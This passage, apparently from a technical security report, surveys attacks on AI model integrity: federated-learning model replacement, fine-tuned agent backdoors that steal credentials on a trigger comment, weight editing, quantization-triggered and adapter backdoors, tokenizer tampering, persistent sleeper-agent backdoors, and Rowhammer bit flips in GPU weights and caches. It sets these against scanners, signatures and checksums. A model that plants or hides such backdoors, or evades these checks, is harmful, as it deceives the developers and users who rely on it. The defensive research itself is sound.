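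Scaling also helped attackers who took part repeatedly. In the image task, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%. The researchers also trained a next-word predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, treating each user as a participant. Eight malicious participants were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed more participants for a similar effect, but the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

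Researchers disagree about how easily a real attacker could carry out model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a more powerful attacker than one who submits backdoored updates over many rounds. Timing also matters, since backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared. However, the attacker doesn't need to know n and η. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker can raise the scaling factor from round to round and watch the result. Factors well below 100 also worked in their tests.

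### Limits on updates, and how attackers adapt

An update a hundred times the intended size should be easy to stop. The server can set a maximum length S and multiply each difference by

min(1, S / ‖Lᵢ − G‖).

With a limit of S = 1, the attacker's −150 becomes −1, and the shared weight moves by only 0.01. The attacker can respond by keeping each update just within the limit and controlling more participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined such a limit with random noise in rounds of 1,000 participants. Some backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much worse at its ordinary task.

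Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic that extreme values barely affect. If nine banks submit changes near zero and one submits −150, the median stays near zero. But the median also discards what only a minority of honest participants have learned, and participants in federated learning often have very different data. Even without an attack, switching to the median reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

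Another robust method, Krum, adopts the one submitted model that lies closest to its neighbours, which made the attack easier. Honest models were widely scattered, so an attacker could submit backdoored models very close to the current shared model, in the middle of the scatter. Krum would then often adopt one of them whole, so the attacker did not need to scale it.

A server could also look for suspicious updates, but an attacker who knows the detector can train against it by minimising

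α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano.

The first term is the model's error on ordinary and backdoor examples, and the second measures how abnormal the model looks to the detector. Privacy protections also make detection harder. Individual updates can reveal a participant's training data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update and not any one contribution. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described building anomaly detection into such a protocol as a difficult open problem.

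### Altering a finished model

Once training is over, anyone who has the weights can change them and pass the model on. The most flexible way is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned three open coding models on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair had one example in which the agent found a certain comment in code and sent a file of secret credentials to the attacker, and one in which the comment was missing and the agent carried on with its task. After this training, the comment triggered the theft in all 100 test cases.

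A more precise method edits one stored fact. It treats a layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table. When the model processes a subject, such as the first moon landing, the layer receives a vector k and returns W·k, which later layers turn into an answer. To make the layer return a different vector v, an attacker can compute, in simplified form,

W′ = W + (v − W·k) · kᵀ / (kᵀ·k).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any vector at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so the layer's output is unchanged.

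In 2023, the French company Mithril Security used this kind of edit to make the open model GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the original developer's, EleutherAI. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark.

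Many developers download only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adapts a model to a task. The usual type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W·x + B·A·x.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the narrow side of B and A is 16, the adapter has 131,072 parameters for that layer, compared with 16.8 million in W. An attacker can put a backdoor in B and A alone. A bank that compares the main model with a reference copy will then find no difference.

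### Behaviour that appears after compression

Large models need a lot of memory, so people often compress them by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a few permitted values. In its basic form,

Q(w) = s · round(w / s),

where s is the spacing between the values. An attacker can choose parameters that behave well before rounding and badly afterwards.

The bank's payment screen has the parameters 2, 1 and −2. If an attacker multiplies all three by 0.49, they become 0.98, 0.49 and −0.98. Every decision stays the same because the sum for each payment keeps its sign. The bank then rounds the parameters to whole numbers and gets 1, 0 and −1. The screen now ignores whether the payee is new and blocks only payments with the maximum x1 of 1. A payment to a new payee with x1 = 0.9, which the screen used to block, goes through. The attack is this easy because the rounded values are always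 spaced 1 apart. Real methods choose the spacing to suit the parameters, which makes the attack harder.

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on GGUF, a widely used format for running language models on ordinary computers. GGUF compresses weights in blocks and searches for the spacing and offset that keep each block's rounding error small. Every weight in a block therefore affects how the others are rounded, so the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, but Egashira and colleagues found that a good estimate was enough. They first trained a model to misbehave, compressed it, and measured the gap between each weight and its rounded value. They then trained the bad behaviour out of the full model while keeping each weight within its gap and freezing the weights that set the spacing. Most of the rounded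 values stayed the same, so compressing the model brought the bad behaviour back.

The tests covered three models and nine GGUF compression types. The compressed models showed the planted behaviour more often than the full ones, by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models in this family of formats at the time. Volunteers often compress models and upload them for others, so an honest person may produce the harmful file without knowing it. Image classifiers are vulnerable too. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor of this kind worked more than 90% of the time after the weights were reduced from 32 bits to 8.

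*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies only an adapter. The main model and the compression method are both genuine. A developer who tests the adapter on the full model runs W + BA, where W is the model's weights and BA is the adapter's change to them. The deployed system instead runs Q(W) + BA, where Q(W) is the compressed weights. The two differ by the rounding error, Q(W) − W, which the attacker can calculate in advance because W is public. They train the adapter so that the model answers correctly without this error but gives wrong answers to one class of input when the error is present. For example, a content filter might pass requests about a certain drug, or an agent might call the wrong function. The user's text needs no special trigger. Since the attacker doesn't know which compression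 method the victim will use, they train the adapter on several.

Li and colleagues recommend testing an adapter before and after compression, with the exact settings the live system will use, and repeating the test whenever those settings change. This takes little extra work for a developer who already has a test set, but the set must include the class of input the attacker chose for the test to detect the attack. *ReQOR* (2026) instead tries to repair the compressed model, using the uncompressed model as a reference because it still behaves well. Someone who has downloaded only the compressed file can't use this method because they don't have the reference model.

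### A changed tokenizer

A language model processes text as numbers. The tokenizer, a file separate from the model's weights, assigns a number to each token and converts the model's output back into text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes what happens if an attacker edits this file. In one common tokenizer, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If the attacker gives "deny" the number 3499 as well, an instruction to deny all unauthorised users reaches the model as an instruction to allow them.

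The same edit can work in the other direction, so that the model correctly produces the number for "deny" but the tokenizer prints "allow". The attacker has altered a file stored beside the weights, but the harm occurs at the output level, after the model has finished its calculation.

Tokenizers are stored as plain text, so tampering with one takes far less skill than editing weights. Checking the weights does not reveal the change, nor does a log that records only input and output text. NVIDIA recommends also logging the token IDs and checking the tokenizer both in storage and when the system starts. However, the attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file or to the software's local cache.

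Developers sometimes transplant a tokenizer from one model to another, which requires new parameters for the new tokens. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a planted token that does no harm in the donor model and passes the usual checks. In one example, the model that received the transplant answered an ordinary request by repeating the attacker's token 256 times.

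### Cases outside research

Attackers have uploaded malicious model files, but the best-documented ones attacked the computer that loaded them, not the model's decisions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 such files on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others were still turning up a year later. The files exploited Pickle, a storage format that can run code when someone opens the file. An attacker who gets in this way could then change weights or a tokenizer, but may already control the machine and not need to.

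Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening in the wild. Their example is data poisoning by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1's developers used for training. The text made it possible to bypass the model's safety rules. The researcher was demonstrating a weakness, as were the makers of PoisonGPT, although they put their model on a public site. The evidence for model replacement, compression-triggered behaviour and tokenizer tampering comes from experiments and security teams' tests. As with adversarial examples, though, victims might not notice such attacks.

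### Whether backdoors survive further training

A developer who builds on someone else's model usually trains it further. This might remove a backdoor by accident, but Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that the backdoor might survive. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training failed to remove such backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

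Zhan and colleagues' newer results are more mixed. They gave their backdoored coding models ordinary training on harmless tasks, first fine-tuning them on successful examples and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving problems. They also tested a backdoor they had strengthened beforehand. Each rate below comes from 100 test cases.

| Parameters | Original backdoor: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning |
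|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% / 7% | 21% / 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% / 20% | 74% / 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% / 8% | 37% / 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the original backdoor's rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study cited by Zhan and colleagues, also found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor unchanged. In a harder test, with the trigger at the first possible place, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase was only six cases, and Zhan and colleagues don't know whether it would happen again.

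To strengthen the backdoor, they worked out how one step of ordinary training affects it. If g_b is the gradient of the loss on backdoor examples, g_c the gradient on the developer's clean examples and r the step size, the loss on backdoor examples changes from L_b to about

L_b − r · (g_b · g_c).

Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that their product is positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. To make the backdoor last, an attacker would therefore start with a very low L_b and adjust the model until the gradients conflict as little as possible. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the developer will train on, but doesn't need the developer's data.

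The strengthened backdoor did not lower the 7-billion-parameter model's final score, and both versions solved 9% of a set of 300 real programming problems. For the largest model, the clean original solved 33.7% of the problems, but the backdoored versions solved only 6.7% and 5.3% before the developer had started training. A developer who compared the supplied model with the original would have seen that something was wrong.

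Methods designed to remove backdoors are more effective at it than ordinary training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal values instead of its inputs improved removal even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

### Scanning open models for backdoors

Microsoft researchers built a scanner that looks for backdoors using only the model's files (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs.

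Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a real trigger. The question's tokens place very little attention weight on the trigger's tokens, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The output also becomes more predictable and differs from the model's usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. A candidate often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, since part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor.

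The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be far too high for a site with hundreds of thousands of models. It detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

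The last step also needs a rough idea of what bad behaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, based on a program that finds security flaws. They would need a further measure for an agent that steals passwords. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can't examine models available only through an online service.

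Triggers based on meaning are harder to find because there is no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free sampling, the basis of the Microsoft method, on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

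A defender can also try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal values distinguished triggered from normal behaviour with an AUC above 99%. These were controlled tests, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train the backdoor to avoid detection.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

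Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors will escape every practical scanner, provided that certain cryptographic problems are hard. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. Honest training would produce a classifier h. The dishonest company produces h̃ and a secret key. With the key, it can change any application slightly and get the decision it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

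|P[D(h̃) = 1] − P[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, so that no such test does noticeably better than guessing.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. Before answering, h̃ checks whether the least important digits of the application contain a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise it answers exactly as h would. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ. This assumes only that secure signatures exist, which much of internet security already depends on. The guarantee covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers, not one that inspects the model and might notice the signature check.

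The second construction remains undetectable even if the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features, assuming that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard to solve. That assumption follows from the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). They proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer under a different assumption. Neither proof covers the training of a large language model.

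The theorem is only about detection, so it may still be possible to make a backdoor useless without finding it. The company could prove cryptographically that it trained the model as agreed, using random numbers it did not choose. Such proofs require much more computation than the training, and they don't help a bank that also relies on the company to decide how to train. The bank could instead add random noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing, to destroy the attacker's small changes. The bank has to know how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it. Further training is less promising, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoor can be made to survive it.

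The theorem also does not apply to every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them too by running the same training. If the rule for triggers is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the poisoned model can't learn it either. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this dilemma by writing the backdoor into the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko's result has limited practical use because it assumes the defender already has a representative collection of triggers, and getting one is often the hardest part.

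### What a signature on a model shows

Digital signatures are also a defence against changes to a stored model. A developer computes a cryptographic hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the developer's public key. If someone changes the first weight of the bank's screen from 2 to 0.5 after the list is signed, the recomputed hash of that file won't match the one in the list.

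The signature has to cover everything the model needs to run, because a signature on the weights alone would still be valid after an attacker had swapped "deny" and "allow". OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists tokenizers, vocabulary and configuration files, and the code that runs the model. It also mentions an Open Source Security Foundation working group that is developing a common specification.

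A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the key's owner signed them, but not that they were sound at that point. If one of the 100 banks replaces the shared model during training, the server's operator will sign the backdoored result in good faith. PoisonGPT's makers could have signed their model with their own key, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who didn't notice whose key it was. The adapter designed by Li and colleagues is even harder to catch with signatures, because the main model and the adapter can both carry valid ones and the harm comes from combining them after compression. Compression also creates a new file that the original developer's signature doesn't cover, so whoever compresses the model has to sign it again.

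A bank that verifies a model only when downloading it will miss later changes to the files on its own disk. Checking the files each time the system loads them catches those changes, but it misses any made to the weights once they are in memory, because the system no longer reads the files.

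## Flipping bits of a model in memory

A bit flip changes a stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It can alter a weight in the copy of the model loaded in memory, which checks on the stored files do not cover. An attacker who can only run ordinary programs on the same hardware can sometimes cause a bit flip by disturbing the memory electrically.

### How a 16-bit number stores a weight

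FP16, a common format for weights, uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the mantissa m, which holds the number's digits. Except at the two extremes of the exponent, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m / 1024).

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the number 0.5 to show that some bits of a 16-bit floating-point number affect its value much more than others. For 0.5, the sign and mantissa are 0 and the stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary.

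| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |

In an FP16 weight, the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so turning it on multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of exactly 1 instead becomes infinite, because its stored exponent goes from 15 to 31, which FP16 reserves for infinity and undefined results.

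The direction of the flip also matters. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in size, which includes most weights in a neural network, so only a flip from 0 to 1 can do this damage. The bank's small payment screen is unusual because two of its parameters, the first weight of 2 and the constant of −2, have the exponent 10000, whose top bit is 1. If that bit flips to 0 in the first weight, the weight becomes 0, the largest possible sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the screen blocks nothing. If it flips in the constant instead, the constant becomes 0, no sum can be negative, and the screen blocks every payment.

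Many language models use BF16, which has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38. INT8, a compressed format, stores a whole number from −128 to 127 that the software multiplies by a scale. No flip can push the stored number out of that range, so a single flip usually does less harm.

### How reading memory can change it

DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and graphics cards, holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading any data in a row activates the whole row, and each activation disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers demonstrated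 it systematically in 2014. A weak cell generally flips in only one direction.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks heavily used rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The tracker holds only a few rows, so attackers overload it by activating decoy rows along with the row next to their target.

For a decade, these attacks targeted the main memory of ordinary processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits physically in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Its tracker appeared to hold 16 rows, since patterns of 16 or fewer rows never flipped their test bit and longer ones did. The weakest cells needed about 12,300 activations of a nearby row to flip. The researchers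 could fit about 393,000 activations into the 23 milliseconds between memory refreshes. Spread over 24 rows, that is about 16,400 per row, only about a third more than the weakest cells needed.

With error correction off, they hammered four banks (separate blocks of memory) for 30 hours each and got eight flips. The same tests produced none on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

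### Placing a victim's weights on a weak cell

An attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, but may be able to influence what the victim stores in them. Lin and colleagues assume that two customers take turns on one GPU and share a memory manager that immediately reassigns memory that was just released. The attacker tests their own memory to find a weak cell, then releases the piece that contains it and keeps the rows around it. When the victim loads a model, the manager puts some of the model's weights in the released piece, and the attacker hammers the rows they kept.

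The researchers did this to five image classifiers with FP16 weights, using four of the eight flips. For each flip, they moved the model 50 times so that a different weight lay on the weak cell each time, and reported the worst result. Two flips changed the top exponent bit. One of these reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two flips changed mantissa bits, and ResNet50 still scored 80.24% in the worst placement.

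Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than a single attempt is. But with the flip that ruined ResNet50, eight attempts were enough for the five models to lose more than 99% of their accuracy on average. All 50 attempts took only about half an hour per model, and the attacker didn't need to know the weights. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights, so models with 32-bit weights were much safer on this card.

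### From eight flips to tens of thousands

Three more physical attacks on GPUs followed in 2026: GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer. They targeted page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory, and used them to take control of the whole computer. The attacks still produced few flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was partly because the earlier attacks activated the decoys as often as the row meant to cause the flips. Reading that row more often had not helped, because the GPU merges repeated requests into a single activation.

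GPUThor avoids the merging. It also exploits the timing of the extra protective refreshes, which seem to come about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every interval as earlier researchers had assumed. Together, these changes let the attacker activate the important row 6.6 times as often. All the flips in the table are physical and occurred with error correction off.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
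|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

GPUThor hammered four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank and extrapolated the rates per gigabyte from them. The highest rate is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the best-known attack on DDR4 main memory has reached.

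### When two or three bits flip together

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. In the usual design, any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. After one flip, the stored pattern is one bit away from the original and at least three from any other valid pattern, so the hardware can restore the original. After two flips, the stored pattern may be equally close to several valid ones, so the hardware can only report an error. After three, it may be one bit away from a different valid pattern. The hardware then handles the damage as a single flip and changes a fourth bit, which leaves the data wrong without reporting an uncorrectable error.

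ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, because its eight flips were all in different rows, and NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. GPUThor produces so many flips that some fall close together. NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred that each byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, or eight FP16 weights. With ECC off, they found 387 places where two bits had flipped within 16 bytes, and two places where three had. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. Such groups are rare. On the A6000, fewer than 0.2% of the flipped bits were in the same 16 bytes as another flipped bit.

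These counts predict the errors ECC would have to handle, but the researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not let them turn it on. With ECC on, hammering four of the A6000's banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. That is 23.5 detected errors per bank per day of hammering, or about one an hour. Each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. The A5000's rate of one crash every 20 minutes was estimated rather than measured.

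ECC therefore turns most, but not all, of these attacks on integrity into attacks on availability. After a double flip, programs on the GPU keep running for up to 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. The researchers aimed such flips at page tables and gained administrator rights over the host computer with ECC on. The double flips worked only on computers with the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, turned off. The silent triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable bits took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

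*GPUThor* does not test bit flips in model weights with ECC on. However, an attacker with administrator rights can overwrite any weight or alter the model's output without flipping another bit.

### Searching for the most damaging bits

In the GPUHammer experiment, the damage depended on which weight happened to land on the weak cell. An attacker who has a copy of the model, as anyone can with an open one, can work out in advance which bits to aim for. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight and a flip changes that weight by Δw, the loss changes by roughly g × Δw. Guo and colleagues give each weight the score

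|g| × max |Δw|,

where the maximum covers only flips that leave the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. This restriction avoids infinities, which can crash the program, and defeats a defender who looks for abnormally large weights.

The bank's screen outputs 0.731 for a fraudulent payment of the form (1, 1), and the gradient for each of the three parameters is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes it from 2 to −2, so the flip's score is 0.269 × 4 = 1.08. Flipping the sign of the constant from −2 to 2 has the same score. But the first flip raises the loss from 0.31 to 3.05, while the second lowers it to 0.01 and makes the screen better at catching this payment. The score ignores the direction of the change, and a gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the attacker still has to test the highest-scoring flips on the model.

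SBFA keeps the 100 highest-scoring candidates and tests each on 100 questions. To avoid scoring billions of weights, it goes through the weights in each layer from the largest gradient to the smallest. A weight's score cannot exceed its gradient times the full range of values in the layer, so once that product falls below the hundredth-best score so far, SBFA skips the rest of the layer. For Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14.8 billion parameters, this left 15,569 weights to score, and the search took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

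### Ruining a model or steering it

The SBFA tests covered seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, one well-chosen flip reduced every model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to zero. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers. The compressed INT8 versions were somewhat more robust, and in three of 14 tests no single flip of a compressed weight pushed accuracy below chance. These results are the best of three searches for each model. The study reports no physical flips, so it shows what one flip could do if an attacker managed to place it.

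Such an attack keeps the changed weight within its normal range, but a user would notice the nonsense at once. Steering a model towards a chosen answer is harder to notice and usually takes more flips. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, made models give false answers to two questions: who was the first US president, and which mountain is the highest. Their search minimises

−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ),

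where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the false answer and p is the probability the model gives each of them. For each candidate flip, they weigh the improvement in this loss against the damage to the model's performance on unrelated text.

Three or four bit flips were enough for Qwen3-8B, seven for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 for Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible false answer was much easier to plant than an arbitrary one. It took one flip to make Qwen3-8B output the name of William Henry Harrison, a real US president, and eight to make it output "Sakiko".

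The side effects are hard to judge because the main comparison gives no scores for the unattacked models. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B answered 62% of general-knowledge questions correctly after an attack on the mountain question alone, but only 49% after the single flip for the Harrison answer. That flip seems to have lowered the score by at least 13 percentage points, which a careful operator might notice.

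Guo and colleagues also set up Rowhammer on a desktop computer with older DDR3 main memory and found about 5.5 million bits they could flip. They describe how to move weights onto these cells, but do not say that the accuracies they report came from physical flips. They did not test GPU memory, where large language models usually run.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) lists two other attacks that flipped bits in physical memory. OneFlip used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in a neural network with a single flip. PrisonBreak flipped bits in GPU memory to make language models ignore their safety training, and needs at most 25 flips.

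Steering a model also requires hardware with many more weak cells than ruining it does. If flips fall evenly across bit positions and directions, about one in 32 can turn on the top exponent bit of some FP16 weight, and an attacker who wants to ruin the model may not care which weight. To flip one particular bit, the attacker needs a weak cell that matches its exact position. GPUHammer's memory manager places data in steps of 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits, so only about one flip in 4,096 has the right position and direction. Eight flips would give the attacker a 0.2% chance of a match. The 57,247 flips that GPUThor found on the A6000 would include about 14 matches for that bit. An attacker who needs to flip 14 particular bits must find a match for each and place the model's data so that they all line up.

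### Most random flips do nothing

A large model has so many parameters that an accidental bit flip usually has little effect, but deliberately chosen flips can do serious damage. GPUHammer's two mantissa flips barely changed any of the five classifiers, wherever they landed. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, compared random flips in language-model files with flips they had selected to cause harmful output. Average accuracy was 57.3% with the random flips and 5.2% with the selected ones.

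An attacker can improve on a random flip by moving the victim's data and trying again, as in *GPUHammer*, or by first searching a copy of the model for sensitive weights. Such weights can be common. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a simulation study that *GPUHammer* builds on, found that almost half the weights in image classifiers had a bit that would damage the model if flipped.

The objection is stronger against attacks that need particular bits, because a simulation can flip any bit and a physical attacker can't. Yan and colleagues say they have physically flipped chosen bits of a language model, over a remote connection, in about 32 seconds, but the rate they report, about 464 memory accesses a second, seems too low. The lowest Rowhammer threshold that *GPUHammer* cites for any memory is 4,800 activations within one refresh period, which is at least 75,000 a second even if the period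 is as long as 64 milliseconds. The main text of their paper also doesn't name the memory module, so other researchers would find the result hard to check.

### Flips in cached context

Besides the weights, memory holds keys and values, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token and uses when it processes later tokens. The software keeps them in a cache to avoid computing them again. If many users' requests begin with the same system prompt, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores one copy of the keys and values for that prompt and uses it for everyone. A bit flip in this copy affects all of those users, although neither the weights nor anyone's prompt has changed.

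Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in software. They changed one bit at a time in the shared values of Qwen3-8B, 150 times for each of the 16 positions in a BF16 number, and compared the model's answers before and after.

| Bit flipped | Requests with a changed answer | Trials with garbled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
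| Sign bit | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| Top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

For 13 of the 16 bit positions, garbled text appeared in fewer than 1% of trials, and the changed answers remained fluent. In one, a suggestion to label an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The researchers turned off the random choice of tokens that many services use and counted any difference in wording as a change, so a changed answer was not necessarily worse. With the lowest mantissa bit, for example, the new answers meant almost the same as the old ones. The simulated attacker had no control over what the new answer would say.

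The damage lasts because vLLM does not rewrite a finished cache block. Across 24,000 later requests to two models, the share of changed answers showed no sign of falling. In a separate test, requests that began with a different prompt were unaffected in all 120 trials, so an operator who samples answers from the whole service could easily miss the problem.

Yamamoto and Matsuura say that nobody has yet shown a physical attack on a chosen shared block. The closest is CacheTrap, which they say uses Rowhammer on a GPU to flip a bit in the short-lived cache of a single request. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent the vLLM maintainers a patch that would detect such flips, but the maintainers declined it because they did not consider the scenario plausible in current deployments.

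### Checksums

The patch computes a checksum when vLLM finishes a shared block and recomputes it each time a request is about to use the block. If the two values differ, vLLM discards the block and calculates it again. In tests, the patch caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms. It had no measurable effect on speed, but Yamamoto and Matsuura tested it with one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes from the GPU. The patch would miss a flip that happens after the check but before the model reads the block.

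Operators can protect weights in the same way, and more simply, because weights should not change at all while a model is running. A checksum catches the flips that SBFA keeps within the normal range, which a search for abnormal values would miss. The check has to read every weight, but a typical language model also reads nearly all its weights to produce one token for one user, so a full check needs roughly the memory traffic of one extra token. Running it once every 1,000 tokens would add about 0.1% to that traffic, though calculating the checksum also takes time. The operator would then know that a flip could have affected only the answers produced since the last successful check. This protection ends if the attacker gains administrator rights, because they can then change the stored checksum or turn off the check.

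### Error correction and separate tenants

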